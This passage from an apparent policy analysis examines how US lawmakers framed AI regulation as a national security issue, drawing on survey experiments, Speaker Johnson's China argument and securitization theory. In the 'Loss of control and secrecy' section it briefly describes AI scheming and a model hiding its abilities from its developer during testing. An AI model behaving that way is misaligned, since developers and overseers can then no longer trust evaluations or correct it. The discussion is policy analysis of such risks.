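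Supporters also point out that hardly anyone defends helping terrorists or foreign spies. The House committee's unanimous vote for the terrorism bill fits that view, but the bill called only for an annual report. The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act found that agreement about a threat is much harder to keep once someone proposes a remedy that costs money.

### What surveys and experiments can add

Congress has produced few comparable cases, so experiments on voters might help show whether the security framing matters. An experimenter can randomly assign people to see different arguments about the same policy, which members of Congress can't do.

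GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. One group read an argument for staying ahead of China, another read a warning that an AI arms race could lead to war, a third read an appeal to the common interests of humanity, and a control group read no article. Everyone then rated two policies, more investment in military AI and more cooperation with China.

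The articles did little to change people's answers. Many people supported both policies, so they may not have seen a conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it. The researchers concluded that anyone warning about an arms race needs to explain the trade-offs. But the experiment took place before chatbots became popular and concerned military spending, not rules for AI companies.

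*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between sets of AI rules whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature affected people's choices. People preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

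People who saw AI as very risky, or knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation, while political ideology made no clear difference. A security argument might therefore increase support if it convinced people that the risk was high, though a good safety argument could do the same. The ideology result pools seven countries and may not hold in the United States, where Republicans were more opposed to AI regulation than other voters in a 2026 Change Research poll.

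Many Americans already see AI as risky. In a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, 36 percent of voters called AI a big threat, 35 percent called it concerning, and 8 percent found it exciting (Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence*). The group also tested which messages people found compelling by showing them quotations from prominent figures such as Sam Altman, without naming the speakers so that their reputations wouldn't affect the results.

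None of these studies gives some people a security argument and others a safety argument for the same binding rule. Even a clear result from such a study would only partly apply to Congress, where a few committee chairs and party leaders decide which bills get a vote.

### Loss of control and secrecy

The main drawback of a narrow security framing is that it can leave out dangers that don't come from an enemy. If S. 5616 had passed, it would have created a strong regulator with no clear authority over loss of control, one of the most serious risks.

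This is a choice, not a necessary result of the security framing. The ATOMIC Act, for example, covers some kinds of scheming. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act. He also called for a markup in September, which does not appear to have happened.

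An attack on another company is easy to describe as a security problem, but a model that hides its abilities from its developer during a test, without damaging anything, is much harder to fit into a bill about foreign adversaries or terrorists. Such behavior may still be the more useful warning, because the developer has time to act on it.

Critics also worry that security agencies will keep their work secret, an argument Trahan made for giving the job to the Commerce Department. It is unclear whether the NSA has finished its guidance, which supports their concern. But Congress can ask security agencies for public reports, as it did when it created the Pentagon's AI committee, and the terrorism bill would require one too. How much the public learns depends on which reporting requirements the sponsors put in the bill and can keep there.

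### The reply about China

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson used national security to argue against new AI rules. On September 13 he said Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he said a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

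None of the 22 bills would impose a general moratorium. Johnson was mostly answering warnings from the technology industry that AI could wipe out humanity, which he considered overstated. He might well have raised China even if nobody in Congress had used a security argument, so it would be unfair to blame the sponsors of security-framed bills for his reply. But they made his reply harder to dismiss, because they had already agreed that the American lead was worth protecting.

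How strong his objection is depends on how long a bill would delay a company. The estimates of the lead cited in *The Cipher Brief* start at seven months. The 90-day review in S. 5616 looks long by comparison, at about two-fifths of that lead, and the 45 days in Warner's September bill are still about a fifth.

But S. 5616 did not restrict internal use, so a developer could have trained its next model during the review. The review would have delayed sales and the benefits to users much more than it delayed research. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could reduce the lead more because it would also stop internal use, but officials could issue one only for an imminent catastrophe.

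Incident reports take little time, so Johnson's argument hardly applies to them. His argument even supports stronger rules on guarding model weights, since theft also threatens the US lead. Warner also rejected the choice between safety and competition. According to the full title of a September PBS News interview, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), he says the country can do so without losing the race to China.

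Political scientists have studied this kind of argument for decades. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called it securitization. A speaker claims that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and uses the threat to justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can debate and bargain over them.

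By that standard, the sponsors of S. 5616 tried to securitize frontier AI and failed. Congress later passed fairly routine measures, such as guidance and a new committee. The Commerce Department came closer to an emergency measure in June 2026, when it used export controls against two Anthropic models without a new law.

The theory also helps explain why the China reply is awkward for the sponsors. Romney's group wanted to protect people from weapons that AI might help someone build, while Johnson wanted to protect the country's technological lead. Both made national security arguments, so a member who cared deeply about national security could agree with either.

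*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security gives opponents of regulation a "nearly irresistible" argument by turning a choice among several reasonable policies into a question of national survival. It cites AI companies' submissions to the White House, including one in which Google described a "global AI competition".

The article's phrase "nearly irresistible" is too strong. In 2025 Congress twice declined to override state AI laws, despite pressure from Republican leaders, and it told the Pentagon to set security rules for AI contractors. But the article is right about the direction of the argument, because someone who believes that second place means disaster will find it hard to accept even a short delay.

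Invoking China doesn't reliably help supporters of new measures either. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done" (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). The ban on DeepSeek at the Pentagon fits that claim, but the GAIN AI Act failed.

Voters seem less committed to the race than Johnson is. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in July 2026, 43 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Three times as many said China was ahead as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. An earlier survey, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, found wider support for American leadership, especially among people who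 said they were familiar with AI.

Voters can want the US to lead in AI and still support regulating it. In an April 2026 survey, most voters chose stricter AI rules even if these meant potentially giving up the lead to China (Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The pollsters made people choose between the two, a harsher choice than most of the bills would require. It is also easy to accept a tradeoff in a survey, and support might shrink if a Chinese company released the world's best model while an American model was waiting for government approval.
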